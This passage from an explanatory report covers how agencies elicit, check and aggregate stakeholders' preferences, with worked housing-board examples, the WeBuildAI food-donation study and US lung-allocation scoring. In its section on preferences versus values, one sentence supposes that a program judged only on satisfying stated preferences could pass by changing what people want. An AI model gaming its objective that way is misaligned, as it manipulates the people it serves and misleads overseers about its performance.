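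Boerstler and colleagues think a single session is enough when preferences are likely to be clear or when 80 to 90 percent stability is acceptable. They recommend repeating hard questions about matters like kidney allocation. Questions about housing belong in the same category.

### When people do something else

Even stable answers may not predict what people do. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, gave 192 students what looked like a real decision. Each student saw one cage with five mice and another with a single mouse. An experimenter explained that the five would get a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock. Sixteen percent of the students did not press the button, whereas 34 percent of another 83 students, who only imagined the situation, said they would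 not.

All the students had also rated ten hypothetical dilemmas about harming one to save several. Those who favoured the sacrifice were more likely to say they would press the button in the imagined version, with an odds ratio of 2.14 (a ratio of 1 would mean no relationship). The ratio for the real decision was 1.35, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers concluded that hypothetical dilemmas predict behaviour poorly, although the ratings did predict how much students doubted their real decision and how uncomfortable they felt.

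Evans and Brandt (2019) criticised the analysis behind that contrast, and the published figures give reason for caution. On the logarithmic scale used for such comparisons, the two ratios are only about 0.9 standard errors apart, so they may not differ at all. The real-life ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.7. Only around 31 students in the real version did not press the button, too few to show much about how they differed from those who did.

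In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) replied to their critics that the study gave good evidence of no association between the hypothetical ratings and the real decision. The original paper reported that the data were 5.6 times as likely with no association as with one, though that figure depends on assumptions about how large an association might be.

A larger experiment, *Beyond Hypotheticals*, used real shocks and human victims. Its 438 participants could let two people receive a painful shock or shock a third person instead. This time, answers to traditional hypothetical dilemmas did predict what participants did.

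These results suggest that hypothetical answers contain some information about who is more likely to act. They can still be a poor guide to how many people will act, as in the mouse study.

How much this matters depends on what the agency wants to know. If it asks applicants whether they would accept a distant apartment so that it can forecast refusals, it should compare their answers with what they do when real offers arrive, and correct the forecast. But an official who says how much need should count relative to speed is making a judgement about policy, and there may be no separate behaviour to compare her answer with. The interviewer can still make the question less hypothetical by explaining how the agency will use her answer.

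### Choices, reasons and games

An agency could avoid hypothetical questions by recording which homes applicants accept, but Julia Li (2026) notes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that circumstances can make people act in ways that don't match their values. An applicant who has to leave a shelter on Friday may take a distant apartment even if the distance matters a lot to her. Even a free choice can have several explanations, since someone who buys solar panels may care about the climate, the electricity bill or both.

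Asking people for their reasons can distinguish between these explanations. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews with 20 members of the public about kidney allocation. Most thought that time on the waiting list should count. Some said this was a matter of fairness to those who had waited longest. Others were thinking of survival. They had heard that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average, and several of them gave weight to waiting time only within that range. A model in which every extra year counts the same would misrepresent their views, even if it predicted many of their choices.

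Sometimes a person's reasons conflict with her choices. *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022) studied this with a survey of 1,376 people about energy policy in a Dutch municipality. Participants divided 100 points among six policies and could explain their choices in writing. The researchers wanted to rank five values for each person: cost-effectiveness, nature, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

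Their simplest method uses only the points. It takes a table showing which values each policy serves and scores each value by adding up the points given to the policies that serve it. Suppose a resident gives 60 points to letting inhabitants organise their own energy, which serves all five values, and 40 to large-scale generation in a few places, which serves only cost-effectiveness and nature. Those two values score 100 each, and the other three score 60 each.

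But suppose her only written reason is that residents should decide for themselves. Her choices rank cost-effectiveness and nature above self-determination, but she mentioned neither. The combined method therefore treats the table as wrong about her and stops counting those two values towards the policy she explained, which lowers both to 40. The other three are tied at 60, and self-determination comes first because she mentioned it.

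Siebert and colleagues justify this with the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that people who value something treat it as a reason when deciding what to do, so a value that influenced a considered choice should appear in the explanation. The correction is crude, though. In this example, leadership overtakes nature although the resident mentioned neither.

*Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) compares these methods with the judgements of two people who read the participants' choices and reasons. Where the two judges agreed, the combined method matched them 2.64 times as well as choices alone did. The written reasons alone worked about as well as the combined method.

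This is weaker support for trusting reasons than it seems. In the table, cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six policies, so the choice-only method ranked it first or joint first for everyone, whatever they chose. Almost any method that accounted for individual differences would have done better. The judges also agreed with each other on only 45 percent of the comparisons they both made, and nobody asked the participants themselves.

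When sources conflict, following up with the person is safer than deciding in advance which source to trust. People may give reasons that make them look good, as discursive psychologists would expect, and software may misread what they wrote. Liscio and colleagues found that contacting the people with the largest conflicts first did not help the software learn faster than contacting people at random. The strategy tended to pick people who had written very little. An agency with time for only a few follow-up calls should instead start with conflicts that could change its decision.

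Games are another way to observe choices. *Serious games for ethical preference elicitation* (Deshmukh, Liang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates one meant to be more engaging than a questionnaire. A housing game could let an official run a waiting list for an imaginary year and see who goes without a home. She would experience consequences that a single question leaves out, but they would still be imaginary, and she might take the game's scoring as a hint about what she ought to want, so the results need the same checks as any other answers.

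### When a preference is not a value

Suppose an applicant has lived in shelters for six years. She says a room with a shared bathroom would be almost as good as an apartment, gives the same answer a week later, and accepts such a room when the agency offers it. Her answers pass every test so far, but she may have stopped hoping for an apartment. A program that learned her preferences perfectly would keep sending her to shared rooms.

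This is one reason to doubt that satisfying people's preferences is the right goal. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) challenges the idea that an AI system should maximise the satisfaction of one person's preferences, or of many people's combined. It argues against treating preferences as basic, whether as an account of what people value, as evidence of it, or as a standard for how a system should behave. It proposes that a system instead follow norms suited to its role, which the people affected could agree on. Under such norms, a housing program might have to offer everyone a private bathroom where possible, including applicants who have learned not to ask for one.

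Li describes a 2025 proposal by Edelman and colleagues to use "thick" models of values, which include a justification for each value. Without that information, they argue, a system may adopt norms that result from manipulation, addiction or unequal power. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) emphasises that people have preferences over different time horizons and form some of them through interaction with the system. A program that learns from one interview may therefore miss longer-term commitments. If a program is tested only on whether it satisfies people's stated preferences, it can also pass by changing what they want.

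The best defence of preferences is that they can be good evidence about a person's welfare, even if welfare consists of something else. Li outlines the economists' version, which treats satisfying preferences as a proxy for welfare, and notes that it fails when people are misinformed or have adapted to hardship. Outside those cases, an applicant usually knows far more than the agency about her health, her family and what she can put up with. If officials could overrule her whenever they thought her preferences didn't reflect her real values, they could justify almost any placement. Replacing preferences with thicker accounts of values would not avoid the practical problems, because someone would still have to ask people for their reasons, which can also be unstable or made up on the spot.

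This defence works for an applicant choosing her own home but not for an official choosing a policy. The official's preferences are evidence of what she thinks is right, not of what is good for applicants, so she should have to give reasons that others can examine.

The practical approach is to treat an applicant's preference as strong evidence and look for signs that it is unreliable. An interviewer can describe homes that people in similar circumstances have received, then ask the question again. If the applicant's answer changes, her earlier answer probably reflected what she thought was available. The agency can also set minimum standards that no preference weight can override, while leaving her free to turn down any home that meets them.

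### A checking protocol

A team can build the following checks into an ordinary elicitation.

1. Repeat a few questions. The team picks one easy comparison and the two that most affect the recommendation, then asks them again several days later with the options in a different order. A changed answer to the easy question suggests inattention or a misunderstanding, so the interviewer should go through it with the person. A changed answer to a hard one suggests that she is close to indifferent, and the program should widen its range for her weights.

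2. Hold some questions back. The program doesn't use these answers to estimate the person's weights, but tries to predict them afterwards. They should resemble the real decision and include close calls, since almost any model can predict easy answers. Five questions per person say little about one individual, but 40 people would give 200 predictions. The repeated questions show how well a model could possibly do. If everyone gives their usual answer to a question 85 percent of the time, two answers from the same person will match only about 75 percent of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), and even a perfect model of their usual answers will be right 85 percent of the time.

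3. Compare the predictions with a simple baseline, such as guessing the most common answer, giving every attribute equal weight or using only the most important attribute. This is how Su and colleagues discovered that their hour-long interviews added nothing. The baseline needs a fair chance of winning, unlike a method that puts cost-effectiveness at the top for everyone. If the elaborate model does no better, the team should use the simple one or ask different questions.

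4. Find out who dropped out. Of the 1,410 people who took part in the study by Keswani and colleagues, 1,227 passed the attention checks and only 404 of those completed at least three sessions. The people who remained may have been unusually patient or consistent. A team can compare the first-session answers of those who left with the answers of those who stayed. It can also work out how much the missing people could matter. If 40 percent drop out and 60 percent of the rest prefer policy A, the true share could be anywhere from 36 to 76 percent.

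5. Show people the model of their own values. This should come last, because seeing the model may change their answers. Siebert and colleagues suggest asking participants to confirm statements such as that privacy matters more to them than social recognition. A trade-off is easier to judge, for instance "You would wait up to six extra months to live near your sister." Since people sometimes approve of inaccurate profiles, the team can show each person her own profile and one based on average weights, without labels, and ask which fits her better. If she rejects both, the interviewer should ask what is wrong before changing any weights, because the attribute she cares about may not be in the model.

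## Combining the preferences of many stakeholders

Suppose a housing board has three members, and an interviewer has estimated each member's utility function well enough to pass every check. The board must still adopt a single policy. The three models show exactly where the members disagree, but not how to resolve the disagreement. The board needs an aggregation rule to do that, and two reasonable rules can produce different policies from the same answers.

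### Three people and four rules

The board is choosing among the three policies from the regret example: A favours need, C favours speed, and B scores 0.6 on both. Nora puts a weight of 0.9 on need, Omar 0.6 and Ruth 0.1, which gives these utilities:

| | Weight on need | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Omar | 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
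| Ruth | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Average | 0.533 | 0.573 | 0.600 | 0.473 |
| Lowest | | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.18 |

Nora and Omar both like A best, so A wins a *majority vote*. The *Borda rule* gives points for each place in a person's ranking, here two for first, one for second and none for last. A gets 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 points, B gets 3 and C gets 2, so A wins again. But B has the highest average utility and is also best for whoever does worst, since nobody gets less than 0.6 from it.

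Majority voting expresses the principle that everyone counts equally and the larger side should win, however strongly the others feel. The Borda rule also counts everyone equally but favors options that people rank highly, even if not first. Choosing the option with the best average result is the utilitarian principle, under which a large loss to one person can outweigh small gains to several. Choosing the option with the best result for the worst-off person is an egalitarian principle, often associated with the philosopher John Rawls.

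They disagree because of Omar. He prefers A to B by only 0.02, while Ruth loses 0.33 if the board picks A over B, yet both voting rules count his slight preference as a full vote. An interviewer could also easily misjudge Omar's weight by enough to change both results. If his true weight were 0.57, he would narrowly prefer B. Each policy would then be one member's favourite, so A would lose its majority, and B would win the Borda count by 4 points to 3.

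Borda results also depend on which options are listed. If someone adds two policies that everybody finds slightly worse than B, first place becomes worth four points. A then gets 4 + 4 + 0 = 8 and B gets 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, so B wins although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Some defect of this sort is unavoidable. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can always respect unanimous preferences, compare each pair of options using only people's rankings of that pair, and avoid making one person a dictator.

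### A common scale between people

Arrow's result applies to rankings. *Finding our common moral values* (Abia, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) points to Amartya Sen's extension of Arrow's framework, which allows for strength of preference and comparisons between people. Those comparisons are difficult to make because a standard gamble measures each person's utilities only on that person's own scale.

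The table's averages depend on the assumption that all members' utilities share a common scale, with 1 for a policy with perfect scores and 0 for one with the worst scores. Multiplying all of Nora's utilities by 1.5 would not change any of her choices, but it would raise A's average to 0.71 and B's to 0.70, so A would win. Choices between gambles cannot show whether Nora's utilities should span a wider range than Ruth's.

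The worst-off rule also depends on the zero point. If we add 0.5 to each of Ruth's utilities, her choices again stay the same, but A's lowest utility becomes Omar's 0.62, and A beats B. Adding a constant to one person's utilities can't change which policy has the highest average, because it changes every policy's average by the same amount. The worst-off rule therefore requires utility levels that are comparable across people, whereas averaging requires only a common unit.

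Putting everyone's utilities on the same scale from 0 to 1 is a convention for giving people equal influence. It is easy to defend for board members, whose utilities express judgements about policy, but more doubtful for applicants, since someone sleeping outside may have far more at stake than someone who wants to move closer to work. The board can at least test how much the convention matters. Here, B keeps the highest average unless Nora's scale is more than about 1.35 times as long as the others'.

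### From majority to minority

Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, propose a method that covers a range of principles with a single formula. They combine two things separately: how people rank their values, and which values each person thinks an option serves. For the rankings, the program looks for the consensus positions *s*ⱼ that minimise

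Σᵢ Σⱼ *a*ᵢ |*r*ᵢⱼ − *s*ⱼ|ᵖ

Here *r*ᵢⱼ is the position person *i* gives to value *j*, and *a*ᵢ is that person's influence. The number *p* determines how heavily large disagreements count. A disagreement of two places counts twice as much as a disagreement of one place at *p* = 1, and four times as much at *p* = 2. As *p* goes to infinity, only the largest disagreement matters, and everyone's influence *a*ᵢ no longer affects the result. Lera-Leri and colleagues call *p* = 1 utilitarian and *p* = ∞ egalitarian.

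We can apply the same formula to the board's weights on need. At *p* = 1 the consensus is the median, Omar's 0.6, which selects policy A. At *p* = 2 it is the mean, 0.533, and at *p* = ∞ it is 0.5, halfway between Nora's and Ruth's weights; both select B. So *p* = 1, which the paper calls utilitarian, selects A even though B has the highest average utility. The formula minimises people's distance from a consensus, which is different from maximising how well they do under the resulting decision. An agency should therefore work out which policy each setting selects before relying on the labels.

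Their first dataset covers 795 participants in the Dutch energy survey, with five values each. At *p* = 1, cost-effectiveness and nature tied for first, ahead of leadership, cooperation and self-determination. From *p* = 2 to *p* = 10, cost-effectiveness ranked first and nature second. At *p* = ∞, the fully egalitarian consensus, all five values tied at position 3, which gave policymakers no guidance. They tied because, among hundreds of people, someone puts each value first and someone else puts it last, and the midpoint is always position 3.

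The other half of the method had a similar problem. At *p* = 1 the consensus was that no value was relevant to any policy, because no value–policy link had majority support. At *p* = ∞ every link scored exactly one half. Only the mean was informative, showing, for example, that 45 percent of participants connected leadership with the municipality taking charge.

The second dataset compares 34 European countries on religiosity and permissiveness. Lera-Leri and colleagues measured each country's preference for religiosity by the share of its citizens who call religion important. This measure is crude because a religious person can also be permissive. When they gave each country equal influence, religiosity scored higher than permissiveness at every value of *p* they reported. When they weighted countries by population, permissiveness scored higher at *p* = 1, where religiosity was at 0.444,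 but religiosity scored higher from *p* = 3 upward. At *p* = ∞, religiosity reached 0.58 under both weightings. This is the midpoint between Georgia's 0.94 and the Czech Republic's 0.22, so the other 32 countries had no effect on it.

An agency can measure the trade-off in moving towards the egalitarian end. In the energy rankings, the largest gap between where a person ranked a value and its place in the consensus fell from three places to two, while the average gap grew by up to 8 percent. Lera-Leri and colleagues recommend plotting how the consensus changes with *p* before choosing a value for *p*, because the point where the consensus moves closer to the egalitarian result depends on the data. That point was near 3 for the energy survey and between 2 and 3 for the countries.

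Abia and colleagues object that the method's formal properties remain unstudied. Lera-Leri and colleagues had cited earlier work on the general formula, including how it treats people and options as interchangeable, but that work doesn't show whether the consensus leads to good decisions. Abia and colleagues suggest measuring this directly by choosing the consensus whose decisions are closest to the ones people would have made themselves.

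### When several positions are better than one

Abia and colleagues also describe two people who both rank security first, but one takes it to mean widespread gun ownership and the other strict gun control. A consensus would put security at the top, with a definition that neither holds. Even when people agree on definitions, they may form groups with different preferences, and a consensus midway between the groups can be a position that nobody holds. Liscio and colleagues recommend computing several consensuses in such cases.

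Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, developed a program that learns one shared meaning for each value, sorts people into groups and gives each group its own weights for the values. It is designed to match each group's weights to its members' choices while keeping the groups distinct. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the same structure and argues that people need shared definitions before anyone can compare their priorities.

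The researchers tested the program on 388 Swiss train travellers who had each made nine choices between two routes. One set of weights on time, cost and comfort matched 80.7 percent of the average traveller's choices, and three sets matched 84.5 percent. About 262 travellers belonged to a group that cared almost entirely about comfort, 88 to one that cared mostly about time, and 38 to one that cared mostly about cost. The program had no data on why people were travelling, yet business trips were more than twice as common in the time group as in the whole sample.

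That is some evidence that the groups are real, though the gain of under four percentage points is modest. The number of groups was also partly the researchers' choice. The program always used as many groups as they allowed, and their score for balancing accuracy against distinctness was highest with two groups. They preferred three because two groups barely improved on one.

Keeping several separate positions is clearly better when the system can treat groups differently. A travel app can show fast trains to one passenger and cheap trains to another, and a housing agency can offer some applicants homes near relatives and others the earliest vacancy. If the agency has to adopt one allocation policy for everybody, it still has to choose between the positions. Seeing them separately is still useful to the board, because an average would hide the fact that two groups want opposite things. A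 compromise may also be the right decision even if it is nobody's favourite, as B is for Nora, Omar and Ruth.

### WeBuildAI and the food donations

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) took real stakeholders through the whole process, from individual models to a joint recommendation. The researchers worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh. Shops and other donors call the nonprofit when they have food about to expire, its dispatchers choose a recipient organisation, and volunteers deliver the food. On a busy day, one dispatcher might place more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose whatever was convenient, and 20 percent of the recipient organisations got 70 percent of the donations.

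Donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest recipient saves driving but neglects poorer neighbourhoods. The researchers asked four groups how to make this trade-off: three members of staff, eight recipient organisations, six volunteers (one of them a couple who answered together) and six donor organisations. Of these 23 participants, 15 completed every individual session.

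The researchers used earlier interviews with stakeholders to select eight factors, including travel time, the poverty rate in the recipient's neighbourhood and the time since its last donation. Each of the 23 participants built a model by answering questions, and 15 also built a second one by writing rules.

1. In the first session, participants answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two recipients should get a donation. A program fitted a weight for each factor, allowing for some randomness in the answers. Neural networks and other complicated models predicted the answers less accurately.
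2. In the second session, the 15 wrote their own scoring rules by assigning points to each factor, and tested them on a few comparisons. Thirteen of them then answered another 50 to 100 questions to update the first model.
3. In the third session, they saw both models as unlabelled graphs, along with every case where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant's answers to 50 new questions. They then chose the model that represented them better.

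The researchers showed participants both models and let them choose between them. Ten of the 15 chose the model fitted to their answers, and five chose their own rule. Among the 14 with complete results, the fitted models predicted an average of 83 percent of the new answers and the handwritten rules 78 percent. One participant chose his own rule although it predicted 76 percent of his answers and the fitted model 90 percent, because he thought policy should follow from principles and didn't trust his case-by-case answers. The method also affected the answers. One member of staff found that the comparisons made her think about travel time, whereas writing a rule made her think about poverty and income.

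When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks every eligible recipient, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. A dispatcher sees the top twelve organisations, with their scores and each group's average ranking, and makes the final decision.

In *WeBuildAI*, all but one of the participants who discussed the voting thought the groups should have unequal influence. Averaging their suggestions gave staff 46 percent of the votes, recipient organisations 24 percent, volunteers 19 percent and donors 11 percent. Most participants gave staff the largest share because staff know the whole operation. Donors mostly put themselves last, since their involvement ends when the food leaves the building.

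The researchers then ran the system on 1,760 past donations from five months of 2018.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Voting system | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality of donations between recipients (Gini index, 0 = equal, 100 = one gets all) | 68 | 42 | 32 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients with the fewest | about 5% | about 20% | |
| Median poverty rate in recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% | |
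| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles | |

The system therefore spread food more evenly and sent more to poor areas without longer drives. But these results come from a simulation that included only some of the constraints dispatchers face. A recipient might have turned down a donation, or no volunteer might have wanted to make the trip. Lee and colleagues also compared the vote only with dispatchers' decisions and random choice. A single staff member's model, applied consistently to all 380 recipients, might have done as well, so the results support using an explicit rule more clearly than they support voting.

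### Whether people would lie

Once people know how a rule works, they may gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose the housing board picks the policy with the highest average utility. If Omar claims a weight of 0.75 instead of 0.6, the average weight rises to 0.583 and A wins with an average utility of 0.608. He gains 0.02 and Ruth loses 0.33. Under the Borda rule, Ruth can similarly pretend to like B best, which ties it with A at four points each.

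The median is harder to manipulate in this example. Ruth's weight is already below it, so claiming a weight of 0 would not move it, and claiming more than 0.6 would move it further from her view. The fully egalitarian setting is easier to manipulate because it depends entirely on the extremes. Liscio and colleagues warn that even one false report can significantly change its result.

*WeBuildAI* argues that lying about preferences is unlikely to benefit a stakeholder in its system, because each model votes on many unpredictable donations and has only an indirect effect on any of them. This is convincing for a single donation, but a large food pantry that exaggerated the importance of size would gain a little on every donation without having to predict any of them. The gain would be small, because the eight recipient organisations have only three votes each out of 100, but it would be larger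 if all the big pantries did the same. Lee and colleagues accept that the question needs to be tested in real use.

An agency can reduce the temptation to answer dishonestly by asking people about policies before they know which cases will come up, and by limiting the influence of the model of any one person's preferences. It can also rerun the decision with each person's answers removed in turn. If removing one person's answers changes the result, the agency should look at them more closely, though an unusual view is not evidence of dishonesty.

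### How many votes each group gets

The division of votes can matter more than the choice of rule. If Ruth represented applicants and the board counted her three times, C would win by majority, Borda points and average utility. B would still win only under the worst-off rule.

In the food service, the three staff members had about 15 votes each, five times as many as a recipient organisation and eight times as many as a donor. Their knowledge of the operation is a good reason to consult them, but a weaker one for letting them decide how much poverty should matter. An agency could ask staff about distances and capacity, then give more of the votes on values to the people affected by the decisions.

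The recipient organisations' clients, who eat the donated food, had no votes. Staff of the organisations represented them instead. Lee and colleagues explain that the nonprofit had no contact details for the clients, and that the clients generally knew little about how donations reached them. The participants had an average household income of $65,700, and all but one were white. The researchers planned to recruit clients and more people from minority groups for the next version.

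Open invitations produce the same problem on a larger scale. Abia and colleagues note that Paris's participatory budget, a vote on how to spend part of the city's money, drew 137,622 people in 2023, about 6.5 percent of the population. They cite research in which combining participants' votes with an estimate of the whole society's values largely satisfied both participants and non-participants. This could correct for low turnout, but the estimate requires its own representative sample, and the people it covers never agreed to be represented by it.

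### Legitimacy without power

Participants in the food study came to trust the system and the organisation more. They said that including several groups made the algorithm fairer, and eight felt more sympathy for the nonprofit after trying to make its decisions themselves. However, one volunteer trusted the organisation less when she saw that staff gave little weight to food access, income and poverty, though she still thought the algorithm was fair.

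A sponsor has good reason to want participants' trust, whether or not they have changed anything. *WeBuildAI* describes a policy as legitimate when the people subject to it have good reason to support it, which is a stricter standard than whether they feel good about having taken part. Its participants controlled their own models and the division of votes, but not which groups took part, the final list of factors, or whether the nonprofit would use the system. A dispatcher could also ignore their recommendation. Most participants welcomed this because they thought dispatchers would have information that the algorithm lacked.

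Robertson and Salehi criticise WeBuildAI, among other systems, and argue that combining individual preferences is not enough for democratic governance. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) also lists aggregating preferences mathematically separately from participatory democracy, in which citizens take part in civic decisions themselves. Lee and colleagues concede that a technical tool can't empower everyone equally by itself, since people also need time, transport and a reliable way to be reached. They say an organisation can use people's models as advice or put them directly into the algorithm, and they recommend the second where trust and fair procedure matter most.

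A housing applicant could judge how much power an agency is offering by asking whether participants can add an option or a factor, whether they can stop the system from being used, and whether the agency must answer their objections. Liscio and colleagues similarly say that legitimacy requires consent and explicit channels for dissent. An agency that offers none of this should describe the process as a consultation.

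### Consensus written by a machine

Newer systems look for agreement among opinions that people express in their own words. In the Habermas Machine, people write down their opinions, and a language model drafts statements that the group might accept. The system predicts how each person would rank the drafts. A voting rule then selects one based on those predicted rankings (*Democratic AI is Possible*, 2024). Participants can criticise the selected statement, and the model revises it. *Habermolt* (2026) reports that people in a large British study preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators.

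In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) see value in such tools for discovering common ground and helping people reconsider their views, but warn against making the results binding. They argue that no collective will exists independently of the procedure used to find it. With Nora, Omar and Ruth, for example, "what the board wants" is A under two rules and B under two others. A government that claimed to have found exactly what the people want could also dismiss its opponents as enemies of the people's will. Revel and Pénigaud would therefore treat the results as "compasses" that suggest directions people remain free to reject.

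Revel and Pénigaud acknowledge that election results also depend on the procedure used, and that we still let them bind us. They answer that voters can see how votes are counted and that the count treats them as equals, and everybody knows that everybody else can see this too. A resident could recalculate a Borda score from the published rankings, but she could not check a language model's prediction of how she would have ranked a statement. Their objection is therefore much stronger against machine-written consensus than against a published voting rule.

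A housing agency has to settle some questions in order to assign the next apartment, but it can keep the aggregated result from becoming the decision by default. The board could publish what each aggregation rule recommends, vote in public, give its reasons and set a date for reconsidering. Having a person approve each recommendation is a weaker safeguard, because a busy staff member who always accepts the top name makes the list binding in practice. The agency should record how often its staff choose someone else, and why.

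## Using elicited preferences to drive automated decisions

Once an agency has quantified people's preferences, it must decide how a program should use them. The program can use them as weights in a formula that scores every applicant, use them only to break ties, or treat them as the goal and search for the policy that comes closest to it. Researchers or officials have tried all three approaches for allocating donated organs, which more than 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for.

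### Points for lungs

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the US rules for matching organs to patients. Its older rules sort patients into classes, so someone just outside a boundary ranks behind everyone inside it. In 2018 its board approved *continuous distribution*, which removes the boundaries and ranks patients by their total points, as OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024* (2024) explains. Lung allocation switched to it in March 2023. Each candidate gets a score out of 100 for each lung offer, and the candidate with the highest score has priority. The formula is an additive model that scores patients instead of outcomes.

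OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the original weights and those that replaced them in May 2026.

| Part of the score | 2023 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival on the waiting list | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Access for children and past organ donors | 25 | 23.61 |
| Biology that makes matching hard (blood type, antibodies, height) | 15 | 14.17 |
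| Placement efficiency (distance from the donor) | 10 | 15 |

To help set such weights, the OPTN used the *analytic hierarchy process* (AHP), which Thomas Saaty published in 1977. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) quotes the OPTN's description of the exercise, which is open to anyone. Participants see two attributes, such as blood type and distance, and say which is more important if all else is equal. In AHP, they also rate how much more important it is, usually on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9.

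Suppose a participant compares urgency, benefit from the transplant and distance. Each number in the table shows how many times as important the row's attribute is to her as the column's.

| | Urgency | Benefit | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Benefit | 1/2 | 1 | 4 |
| Distance | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |

To get the weights, the analyst multiplies the numbers in each row and takes the cube root, which gives 2, 1.26 and 0.40. Dividing each by their total of 3.66 gives weights of 0.55, 0.34 and 0.11. With three attributes, this method gives the same weights as Saaty's, which uses the matrix's principal eigenvector.

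Her answers are slightly inconsistent. If urgency counts twice as much as benefit, and benefit four times as much as distance, then urgency should count eight times as much as distance, but she said four. Saaty measured such inconsistency with the index (*λ* − *n*)/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of attributes and *λ* is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which equals *n* only if the answers are perfectly consistent. Here *λ* is 3.054, so the index is 0.027. For random answers about three attributes, the index averages about 0.58. Hers is 4.6 percent of that, under the customary limit of 10 percent, so an analyst would accept her answers.

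That check can't detect the problem that swing weighting avoids, which is that nobody told her which distances to compare.

### How the points move a patient

The lung score shows how much the missing distances matter. Suppose a pair of lungs could go to either Ines or Paul. Ines is 1,000 nautical miles away and has 40 points from everything except distance, while Paul is 100 nautical miles away and has 35. Under the 2023 formula, Ines would have received 7.2 points for distance and Paul 8.8, so she would have led by 47.2 to 43.8.

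Under the 2026 formula, their other points fall slightly, to 37.8 for Ines and 33.1 for Paul. But Ines gets only 3.8 points for distance and Paul gets 13.2, so he leads by 46.3 to 41.5.

The board raised the weight on distance from 10 to 15 and replaced the curve that converts miles into points. Together, these changes widened the gap between a patient at 100 miles and one at 1,000 miles from 1.7 points to 9.5. In the terms of the additive model, the board changed both the scaling constant (the weight) and the local value function (the curve), and most of the effect on these two patients comes from the function.

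### Lungs, kidneys and hearts in 2026

The 2026 review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* finds that continuous distribution appears to have improved access to lungs for short people, women and some patients with antibodies that make matching harder. Patients with blood type O remain at a disadvantage. Staff also increasingly offered lungs out of ranked order.

The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, found that this rise correlated with the 2023 switch, though that doesn't show that the new score caused the skipping. The OPTN board responded in November 2025 by voting for the heavier weight on distance, hoping that shorter trips and fewer hospitals near the top of each list would make the list easier to follow. The board had reason to act even without proof of the cause, because a score has no effect on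 patients if staff bypass it.

The clinicians and transplant recipients on the OPTN's lung committee unanimously opposed the change, according to the Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group. They feared that more urgent patients would die waiting. A simulation by Valapour et al. gives that fear some support. All six sets of weights it compared reduced deaths on the waiting list, by 36 to 47 percent, but the reductions were larger when distance had less weight. RT Magazine reports a later modelling study in which patients with blood type O lost more priority under policies that emphasise distance.

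The board used an emergency procedure that put the change into effect before the usual public comment. HRSA (2026) confirmed in May that the new weights were in force and invited comments until 3 July. In comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, the lung programme at the Penn Transplant Institute said it had not seen sufficient evidence. The Lung Transplant Foundation reported that the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation made the same complaint and also objected to the emergency procedure.

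Kidney and heart allocation has not switched to continuous distribution. According to HRSA's *Modernization in Action* (2025), HRSA told the OPTN in July 2025 to pause all new work on continuous distribution until it had dealt with out-of-sequence allocation. The OPTN reports that the kidney and pancreas committees had already given preliminary values to the attributes in their planned score. The kidney committee's July minutes (OPTN, 2025) list the project as paused.

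The heart committee had been working on its version since August 2022 (Messick, 2024, *Update on Continuous Distribution of Hearts*) and had asked the community to prioritise values in early 2024. Its members objected to the abrupt halt and pointed out that the current heart rules remain flawed (OPTN, 2025, July minutes).

Lynch (2025), in *HRSA Feedback Regarding Potential Implications of Analytic Choices for OPTN AOOS Datasets*, explained the pause mainly on practical grounds, saying that the OPTN had limited money and more urgent safety work. To resume, the OPTN would have to submit a plan for fixing the problem in lungs and another for monitoring the next organ. In September 2025, the heart committee's chair expected a delay of months, up to about a year (OPTN, 2025). HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) set no date and said only that the pause would last until the corrective work was complete.

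### One person's ratings

A scoring rule can also use a single person's weights to choose for that person. In *ValuePilot*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to rate the importance of curiosity, energy, security, happiness, intimacy and fairness from 0 to 1. A neural network estimates how far each possible action in a household situation serves or violates each value, and the program combines those estimates with the person's ratings to rank the actions. Its rankings matched people's own choices better than rankings from several language models, including GPT-5.

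Like AHP answers, the ratings don't refer to any range. The program also moves them toward the extremes before using them, so if someone rates security 0.7 and curiosity 0.3, these become 0.88 and 0.12. Luo and colleagues do this because they think people avoid extreme ratings even when their preferences are strong. That may be true on average, but this person might have meant the ratings she gave.

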